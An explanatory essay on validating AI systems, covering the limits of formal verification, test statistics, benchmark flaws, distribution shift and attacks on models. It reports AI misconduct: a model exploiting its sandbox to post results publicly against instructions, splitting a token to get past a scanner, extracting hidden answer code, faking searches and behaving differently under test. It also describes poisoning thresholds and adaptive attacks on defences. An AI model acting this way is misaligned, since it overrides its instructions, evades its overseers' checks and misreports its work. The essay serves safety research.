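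The number of safe programs a verifier rejects depends on who writes them. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and his sound methods certified 98.2% of them for safety without an error. Programs this small are poor evidence about AI agents. But he also proved that for every sound checker there is a safe program, only slightly longer than the checker, that it can never certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, performs the forbidden action, which is opening a safe. Someone trying to defeat the checker can therefore always write a safe program that it won't certify, though ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. This matters when an AI system writes the programs, as in Pérez-Acle's scenario, because the people running the checker may not know whether a program was written to defeat it.

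### Filtering actions

Jilk proposes a filter, which he calls a "deontological governor", between the agent and its motors. The filter receives the history and the agent's proposed action. If the action keeps the history Good, it goes through, and otherwise the filter substitutes one that does. The filter checks one action at a time, so developers don't have to work out what the agent would do in every possible history. They can verify the filter once and keep it however much the agent learns, though new sensors or motors require a new G. The small controller that supervises the robot in the nuclear store is a simple filter of this kind.

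The filter has to judge an action before it has any effects, so it can enforce only rules about actions. Jilk illustrates the problem with a ban on killing. A rule that lists weapons and poisons is easy to check, but the list will never be complete, and an agent that gains a reward by killing will find a method not on it. The rule "Do not cause a death" covers every method, but to apply it the filter would need to know what causes deaths.

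Jilk therefore also claims that attempts to validate rules against physical outcomes are "futile". Such validation would require a model of the world to work out which actions lead to which consequences. Physics is incomplete, chaotic systems limit prediction, and models of human psychology and society are much less successful than physics.

Jilk is right that validation is futile if it must provide certainty. The formula φ ⇒ ψ already reflects this limit, because it guarantees nothing when φ is false. But "futile" is too strong a description of what validation can achieve. Although weather is chaotic, engineers can design a bridge to withstand any wind up to a certain speed without forecasting particular storms. Jilk accepts that some methods may give "confidence" that one approach is safer than another. He expects even this confidence to be limited, but his argument provides no way to measure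 the limit.

### Systems that build their successors

Filtering actions is harder if the agent can build other agents. G should then include only actions that create well-behaved successors, and Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a successor is well-behaved. Jilk suggests that every successor could carry the same filter, but successors would then need the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the original. It also isn't clear that an algorithm could recognise which actions install the filter correctly.

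Requiring a proof of each successor's safety runs into Gödel's theorem. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system F and takes an action only if F proves the action safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the agent has to prove in F that any action F proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem prevents this, because F can prove "if F proves S, then S is true" only when F already proves S. If the agent could prove the general statement about its successor, F would prove every action safe, including actions that F can also prove unsafe, and F would be inconsistent.

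The successor could use a weaker system that F can prove sound. But its own successor would need an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Jilk reports that the solutions proposed by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and by Weaver all limit what the agent or its successors can do. Russell and colleagues left open whether anyone could overcome the problem.

The obstacle applies to general trust in an equally strong reasoner. The agent may still be able to prove a specific fact about a successor, such as that its motors respond only to the filter. People also rely on formal systems that cannot prove their own consistency, including the logic the seL4 team used for its proofs. They assume that logic is sound, which in effect adds one more item to φ. This seems reasonable while people can examine the assumption, but less so for a system that rewrites itself thousands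 of times without review.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Two of the three authors of the 2015 agenda, Russell and Tegmark, later joined a more ambitious attempt to bring consequences into the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees built from three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
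- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a full proof or with a bound on the probability of a violation.

The world model is a detailed version of φ, and the safety specification is ψ. Nobody has to understand the AI system, because the verifier can check its outputs one by one. This is much like Jilk's filter with a model of consequences added. The proposal ranks world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. The network that stands in for the drone in the 2026 benchmark corresponds to level 1.

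Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by including uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, this gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps, which a controller acting ten times a second takes in about 28 hours. The proposal therefore allows for deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. A monitor would also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a backup controller if they diverged. Repeated verification helps only if it uses new observations to correct the model, since otherwise the risks keep adding up.

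Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about the physical world will only ever describe rough approximations of it. Engineers formally verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He also thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell.

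Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He adds that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. This second objection is weaker against a verifier that checks outputs without analysing the parameters.

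*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof about the model also holds for the world, even if the model allows for much else. This answers the demand for complete simulations, but a model that allows for too much can make the verified system impractical. A model in which any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment is safe to rely on, but a car verified against it could hardly drive through a town. Someone also has to establish that the model leaves out nothing that could really happen, which is the point Hatfield-Dodds raised.

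The dispute over DNA arises partly because the proposal has a modest version and an ambitious one. One passage suggests synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of sequences and a way to recognise them. Another describes a system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. Dickson's criticism is much stronger against the second.

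Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these ideas. One part, Technical Area 2, was to support a general-purpose workflow for using frontier AI within such guarantees. ARIA (2025) describes stopping the selection of a team for it, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists it as cancelled. The programme has turned to tools for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification, with cybersecurity as the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, these tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other artefacts.

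ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI, not to the critics' arguments. Even so, the new focus is on an area where world models are comparatively simple and proofs already work. The full combination of world model, specification and verifier for a general-purpose AI system remains a proposal.

### What a clean test record shows

Testing needs no world model, because the world itself supplies the consequences. Its weakness is the number of tests required to rule out rare failures. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

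(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car with that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below three in a million miles.

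If the requirement is no more than one failure in a billion hours, a test would need to run for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 identical systems in parallel would cut this to about 342 years.

Road deaths are more frequent, so the figures are less extreme. Russell and colleagues put US traffic deaths at roughly 40,000 a year. If Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, that is one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 240 million miles without a death, which would take 2,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, almost two and a half years. After 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would still be 2.4 times the human rate. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 380 million miles, and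 showing that the cars are twice as safe as human drivers would take 480 million miles even with no deaths.

All these figures assume that failures are independent. Cars that run the same software can all fail in the same snowstorm, so a million miles on a thousand clear days may be much less informative than a million independent miles. The figures also assume that the software stays the same throughout. If the manufacturer updates it after 100 million miles, those miles count towards the new version only if someone can show that the update introduced no new ways to fail.

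Test conditions must also match those in which people will use the system. A human death rate for all roads and all weather is a poor comparison for autonomous taxis in one sunny city. The system itself can change those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once used to them. The calculation also offers little protection against attackers, because they do not pick inputs at random.

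Engineers can reduce testing by using redundant parts. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors, and each fails in at most one hour in 30,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour at most once in 900 million hours. Testing each detector for 90,000 hours would support this figure, which would take a little over five weeks with 100 copies of each. But heavy snow could blind both detectors at once, and a direct test of how often they fail together would again take billions of hours.

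## Validating the requirement and its assumptions

The 3/n bound applies to failures, and a failure is any violation of the requirement ψ. If ψ is wrong, a system can satisfy it for a billion hours and do harm the whole time. The bound also assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the test, and this assumption is part of φ. Validation therefore has to check both ψ and φ.

### A vacuum cleaner with the wrong requirement

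Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its dirt container, so it can do best at the task by repeatedly dumping dirt onto the floor and collecting it again.

This can turn out badly. Suppose a floor has 100 grams of dirt, and a robot can collect 5 grams a minute for an hour. Robot A cleans the whole floor in 20 minutes and stops. Robot B collects 50 grams in ten minutes, tips the dirt back onto the floor, and repeats this five more times.

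| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 100 g | 300 g |
| Dirt on the floor after an hour | 0 g | 100 g |
| Average dirt on the floor during the hour | 17 g | 75 g |

If ψ is "collect at least 200 grams in an hour", a verifier could prove that B meets its requirement, while A fails even though it leaves the floor spotless. B's behaviour is *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose.

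It is easy to see why someone might have chosen this requirement. Let D be the dirt on the floor at the start, R the dirt left at the end, and U the dirt the robot puts back. If no new dirt arrives, the amount collected is

C = D − R + U

A robot that cannot empty its own container has U = 0, so collecting the most dirt is the same as leaving the least. Requiring the robot to collect the most dirt was fine until a designer let it empty the container. Other requirements probably go wrong in the same way, because engineers choose a measure that tracks what people want only until the system can do something new.

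Russell and colleagues correct the requirement by basing it on how clean the floor is. Under "at most 5 grams on the floor after an hour", A passes and B fails. But a robot could still pass by emptying its container down the stairs. If its own camera measures the dirt, it could also pass by pushing the dirt under a rug.

### Why nobody can verify the specification itself

Russell and colleagues argue that no proof can settle whether ψ is right. Their argument depends on the lack of a formal definition of "beneficial" separate from ψ. Someone could try to supply one by writing another formal requirement, ψ′, and trying to prove that ψ implies it. This is worth doing. An attempt to prove that collecting 200 grams leaves at most 5 grams on the floor would fail, because robot B is a counterexample. But ψ′ is also a specification, and it might omit the stairs. However many definitions engineers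 compare, they have to check at least one by some means other than proof.

The argument therefore rules out a proof that ψ is right, but not other kinds of evidence. Engineers could learn ψ from what people do, ask people to review it, or revise it after trials.

### Learning preferences from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program learns behaviour that scores well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program observes a person's behaviour, assumes that the person acts rationally or nearly so, and infers a reward function that represents what the person wants. Russell and colleagues thought this might be a viable way to give systems values that nobody can write down. For example, a householder may be unable to define "clean", but a program could learn from watching her that she wants crumbs swept up and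 her child's half-built railway left alone, an exception that a programmer would be unlikely to think of.

The difficulty is that behaviour reflects people's mistakes as well as their preferences. A common formula for nearly rational choice gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where u_A and u_B are the values of the options to that person, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. Suppose the householder has the floor cleaned in the morning on 73% of days and in the evening on the rest. Then β(u_A − u_B) is about 1. She may have a mild preference for mornings that she acts on fairly reliably (β = 1 and a difference of 1), or a strong one that she often fails to act on (β = 0.1 and a difference of 10). More days of the same observations will not tell these apart, because they reveal only the product. If β is negative,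 she tends to pick the option that is worse for her, and the true preference is the opposite of the one she appears to have. A program that assumes rationality will conclude that a smoker who has tried for years to quit simply likes cigarettes.

The learned reward function is itself a formal object, so it takes the place of ψ, and there is still no separate definition of "beneficial" to compare it with. The method also adds assumptions to φ, including a model of how people make mistakes and the assumption that what the program learned from observed situations will carry over to new ones. Russell and colleagues list this carry-over as an open research problem. They also expect that very capable systems trained on rewards may try to manipulate the reward signal. Somebody also has to choose whom to observe, and the data leave out the neighbour downstairs, who hears the robot at six in the morning.

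Preference learning is still a promising way to write a requirement that people can demonstrate but not define. It makes validation no less necessary.

### Review and revision

People can often recognise bad behaviour without a definition of good behaviour. The owner of robot B, for example, would notice the problem within minutes. But reviewers judge particular cases, whereas ψ covers every case. Users and bystanders may also want different things from the same system, and even expert reviewers make mistakes on fairly simple judgments.

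The history of SWE-bench, a test of programming ability published in 2023, shows how often this can happen. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. A model receives the report and the old code, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. These tests play the role of ψ, but what people want is a correct fix. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers judging each one independently, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

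OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
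- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI audited these problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. That is still enough to matter, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a model that solved all the other problems would score 83.6%.

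Other flaws made scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release that introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which suggests that those problems had appeared in its training data and that high scores partly measured what the models remembered.

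OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated check with a researcher's final judgement identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers identified 249. Some tests, instead of being too narrow, accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history instead of solving the tasks, which is another example of specification gaming.

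The audits show that review and revision find real errors, but also that a requirement can still be wrong in a large share of cases after several rounds of expert attention, even on a topic where experts mostly agree about what counts as success. Part of the problem is specific to these benchmarks, which reuse tests that developers wrote to check one particular change. Requirements written for the purpose may do better, although "be helpful" is much harder to specify than "fix this bug".

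### How to count cheating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced the problem of defining success when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

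| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although the model and its attempts are the same in every row. The best way to count cheating depends on what the estimate is for. A company that wants to delegate programming should count cheating as failure, because it does not get the work it asked for. Measuring what the model is capable of is harder, because an attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving such attempts out does not help much, since it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

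METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concludes that the model is not far beyond others in software and research tasks, but it bases this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the way testers stated the requirement may be partly at fault.

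### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

A wrong requirement ψ does harm even when every assumption in φ holds. When φ is wrong, often an assumption was true during testing but became false in use. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If 95% of the test images show daylight, the measured miss rate is

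0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

A taxi company then uses the detector mostly after dark, with 80% of pedestrians appearing at night. The rate rises to 16.2%, although the detector is unchanged. Engineers who know the new proportions can correct for them because they have measured the rates for both day and night, but they cannot correct for snow if the test included none.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured the effect for chatbots in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, they took the beginnings of past conversations, had the model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

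Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this much larger error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. For a model that uses tools, φ therefore has to cover how the tools behave as well as what people ask.

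Designers can respond to distribution shift by restricting where people may use the system. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, speed and weather. The emergency brake's domain includes the limits on speed and grip that its designers assumed. Safety standards for road vehicles also use this concept. Stating a domain protects people only if the driver or the car detects when the car has left it.

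A *monitor* can detect when a system is operating outside its domain. The simplest kind measures a listed condition, such as speed or temperature. Another kind raises an alarm when an input looks too different from the training data, which can catch conditions that nobody listed. This second kind tends to raise many false alarms, because most inputs are ordinary. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from outside the domain, and the monitor detects 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it will correctly flag 95 and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. People soon learn to ignore such a monitor. An attacker can also search for harmful inputs that the monitor accepts.

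Detection must also come early enough to help. Detecting ice only when the car starts to brake is too late, so the monitor must estimate grip beforehand and slow the car down.

### Agents and long-running use

An AI agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps, rarely has a domain as clear as a speed limit, and its instructions are vaguer. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers relevant to validating such agents, gives "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that is only partly specified and depends on context. The paper also notes that evidence about an agent can go out of date as its memory fills up or its tools change.

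Mirto and colleagues assigned each paper one main topic. Only 14 papers were mainly about this last problem, whether evidence stays valid over time, while 105 were mainly about the quality of the agent's behaviour. Two thirds studied agents in simulated environments, and a fifth in real ones. The survey did not assess the quality of the papers, and only one person screened them, so these figures describe what researchers have published on, not how good the evidence is. But they do suggest that researchers know much less about agents after months of use than at the start.

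OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind. After giving limited internal access to a model that can work alone for very long periods, OpenAI observed behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

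In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked an authentication token, the model split the token in two and reassembled it when its program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get around the scanner.

Safeguards that had worked on earlier models depended partly on an assumption in φ that a blocked model would stop. This assumption became false with a more persistent model. The requirement ψ also had a problem, because many of the controls judged actions one at a time, and a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even if each step looks harmless.

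OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were low severity. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that a replayed model may not attempt the same thing again. This is reasonable evidence that revision after trials can deal with known failures, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

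Revision also works best when people can undo the damage. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

Engineers who rely on a test score assume that it reflects the ability or tendency they care about. *Construct validity* is the degree to which this is true. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. A school mathematics exam can lack construct validity when it is used to test a model. Examiners choose easy numbers for students working without calculators, so the model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

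For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in alignment benchmarks, which had targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

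These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also includes nothing published after 2024. Even so, about half the time, a developer who picks a safety benchmark from the literature will find no argument that it measures safety. Test designers have no agreed definition of "harmless", so they face much the same problem as anyone trying to prove that ψ is right.

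### Models that recognise tests

A safety test supports a prediction about real use only if the model behaves in the same way in both. If a model can tell when someone is testing it, this may not be so. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of ordinary conversations, recognises a share r of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testers will then observe a rate of

(1 − r)p

With p at 5% and r at 90%, the observed failure rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Passing every test also becomes less informative, because the 95% upper bound on p after n tests without a failure rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − r)). For 1,000 tests, the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

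Models can recognise many tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from each of the three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

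But a model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Models also sometimes mention unprompted in their reasoning that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on the two groups of alignment tests in Williams and colleagues' study, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes these remarks an imperfect guide.

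Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which altering models' internal awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another experiment, inserting or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers. Since r in the formula should count only tests where recognition changes behaviour, it could be far below the detection rates. Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because its actions there have no real consequences.

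More realistic tests should reduce the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, three measures of test awareness were each within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. But its estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Simulation also misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

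A test may still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a request to handle dangerous material makes a model suspect a test, the same request would also make it suspicious in real use, so the test still predicts what the model will do. Suspicion caused by an unrealistic file system could make the test a poor predictor, because the model will not encounter that file system in real use.

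Better behaviour in tests can also be ambiguous. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. It considers this impossible to check with traditional pre-deployment tests, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

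## Securing a system against deliberate manipulation

Simulated conversations and road tests estimate how often a system fails on inputs from ordinary use, but an attacker chooses the inputs. This is the main difference between *safety*, which in the older engineering sense concerns harm from faults, bad weather and honest mistakes, and *security*, which concerns deliberate manipulation.

### Why one failure in a million is too many

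Suppose a system fails on one input in a million, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A person who sends it ten inputs a day will wait about 270 years for a failure, on average. But someone who can try a million independent inputs will find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Three million inputs raise this to 95%. At 100 inputs a second, sending a million takes less than three hours. The attacker can then resend the same input at will to every copy of the system.

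Attackers rarely have to search at random, because many can measure how close each attempt came and adjust the next one. With recent methods, even an attacker who sees only an image classifier's answers can typically fool it in fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

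A proof that φ implies ψ is more reliable against an attacker than a record of passed tests, because the proof covers every environment in which φ is true, including those the attacker chooses.

The presence of an opponent distinguishes security from safety better than the direction of harm does, and it fits the 2015 definition. Some engineers use the direction of harm, so that safety concerns harm the system does to its environment and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), takes this distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby. It is easy to remember, but it classes a lightning strike on a data centre as a security problem.

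Zhao wants to keep the distinction between safety and security because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. He describes a safety case claiming that a self-driving car has a safeguard for every identified hazard. An attacker could get past the check on software updates and change the threshold at which the car reacts to an obstacle. Reviewers who think only of "*anquan* problems" may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask how the manufacturer protects its updates. A safety measure can also weaken security, as when an emergency maintenance password gives attackers another way in.

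### Four classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025, the latest edition in NIST's catalogue) classify attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. They leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy, and conventional break-ins to the computers that run a model. Four classes cover most attacks specific to learned systems.

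| Class | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs (*evasion*) | The input to a finished model | Stickers on a road sign make a classifier misread it |
| Poisoned training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | A chosen phrase triggers behaviour that the developers never intended |
| Hidden instructions (*indirect prompt injection*) | A web page, email or file that the model will read | An email assistant forwards private messages to a stranger |
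| Extraction | Only the questions put to the model | The model reveals personal details from its training data |

Altered inputs are the oldest of the four, and researchers were already fooling spam filters this way in 2004. Much of the research looks for the smallest change that changes a model's label, but real attackers often use cruder methods. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, and a guarantee against tiny changes would have done little to stop them.

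Hidden instructions work because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text, whereas a conventional program can keep the two apart. The victim is usually the model's user, who asked for a summary of a page in which a third party had hidden instructions.

In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's restrictions on what the model will produce. This does not quite fit the 2015 definition, because the user is authorised to use the system, just not in that way. The NIST taxonomy covers such attacks by adding "misuse" to the three traditional goals of attackers, which are to disrupt a service, corrupt its results or obtain private information.

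Unlike the other attacks, extraction can succeed while the system appears to work perfectly. For some models, a small fixed set of queries recovered over 60% of the confidential instructions that developers had placed before the conversation. Larger models are also more prone to reproduce training data word for word. A requirement that covers only correct answers would miss these leaks, so ψ also has to state what the system must not reveal.

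### How much poison is enough

Developers of large models collect text from so many sources that no one can read it all. Until recently, it seemed reasonable to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain share of that text to manipulate a model. If so, larger training sets would offer some protection, because an attacker would have to supply more documents to reach the same share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. They then compared the model's output with and without the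 phrase.

The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attack had required a constant share of the training text, it would have taken over 5,000 documents to work on the largest models. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of those models' training text.

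A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean documents, so training on more of them does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

Gibberish was a suitable result for an experiment because it is fairly harmless. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough in much larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing subtly insecure code. Developers also train models further before release, which may remove some hidden behaviours, but Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which others survived both additional training by users and safety training. The study removes one reason for thinking that the quantity of data protects a model, but it does not show that anyone can take over a leading model with 250 web pages.

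Developers can defend against part of this by checking where data comes from. Many training sets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after someone compiles the list. If the list includes a *cryptographic hash* of each document, a short code that changes when the document does, developers can detect a substitution, but they can't tell from the hash whether the original document was harmless.

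Another defence provably limits the effect of poisoned training examples. Developers divide the training examples into separate groups, train one model on each group, and let the models vote. If each example's group depends only on the example itself, one poisoned example can corrupt at most one model. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one label and 30 for another. An attacker must change 20 votes to produce a tie, so fewer than 20 poisoned examples cannot change the result.

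The same arithmetic shows why nobody trains large language models this way. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data.

### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences against altered inputs have looked strong until someone attacked them seriously. Vassilev and colleagues list one paper showing how to bypass ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another showing how to defeat 13 published defences. The designers had usually tested their defences against existing attacks, whereas an *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and then designs an attack to defeat it.

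Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some trained the model to resist attacks, some changed the wording of its instructions, and others used a second model to filter inputs or outputs. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted several general search methods to each defence, ran these with ample computing power, and held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12 defences.

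These results are strong evidence against the original figures, but they do not make the defences worthless. The attackers had expertise, time and many attempts, and a filter that fails against them may still stop casual misuse. Suppose a filter independently blocks each attempt with 99% probability. An attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through, but one who loses access after ten attempts has less than a 10% chance. This is a good argument for monitoring accounts and limiting queries, which Vassilev and colleagues also recommend. The argument is weaker if attackers can open new accounts or practise elsewhere. Attacks that researchers develop on openly available models often work on closed ones too, and the closed model's operator cannot observe that practice.

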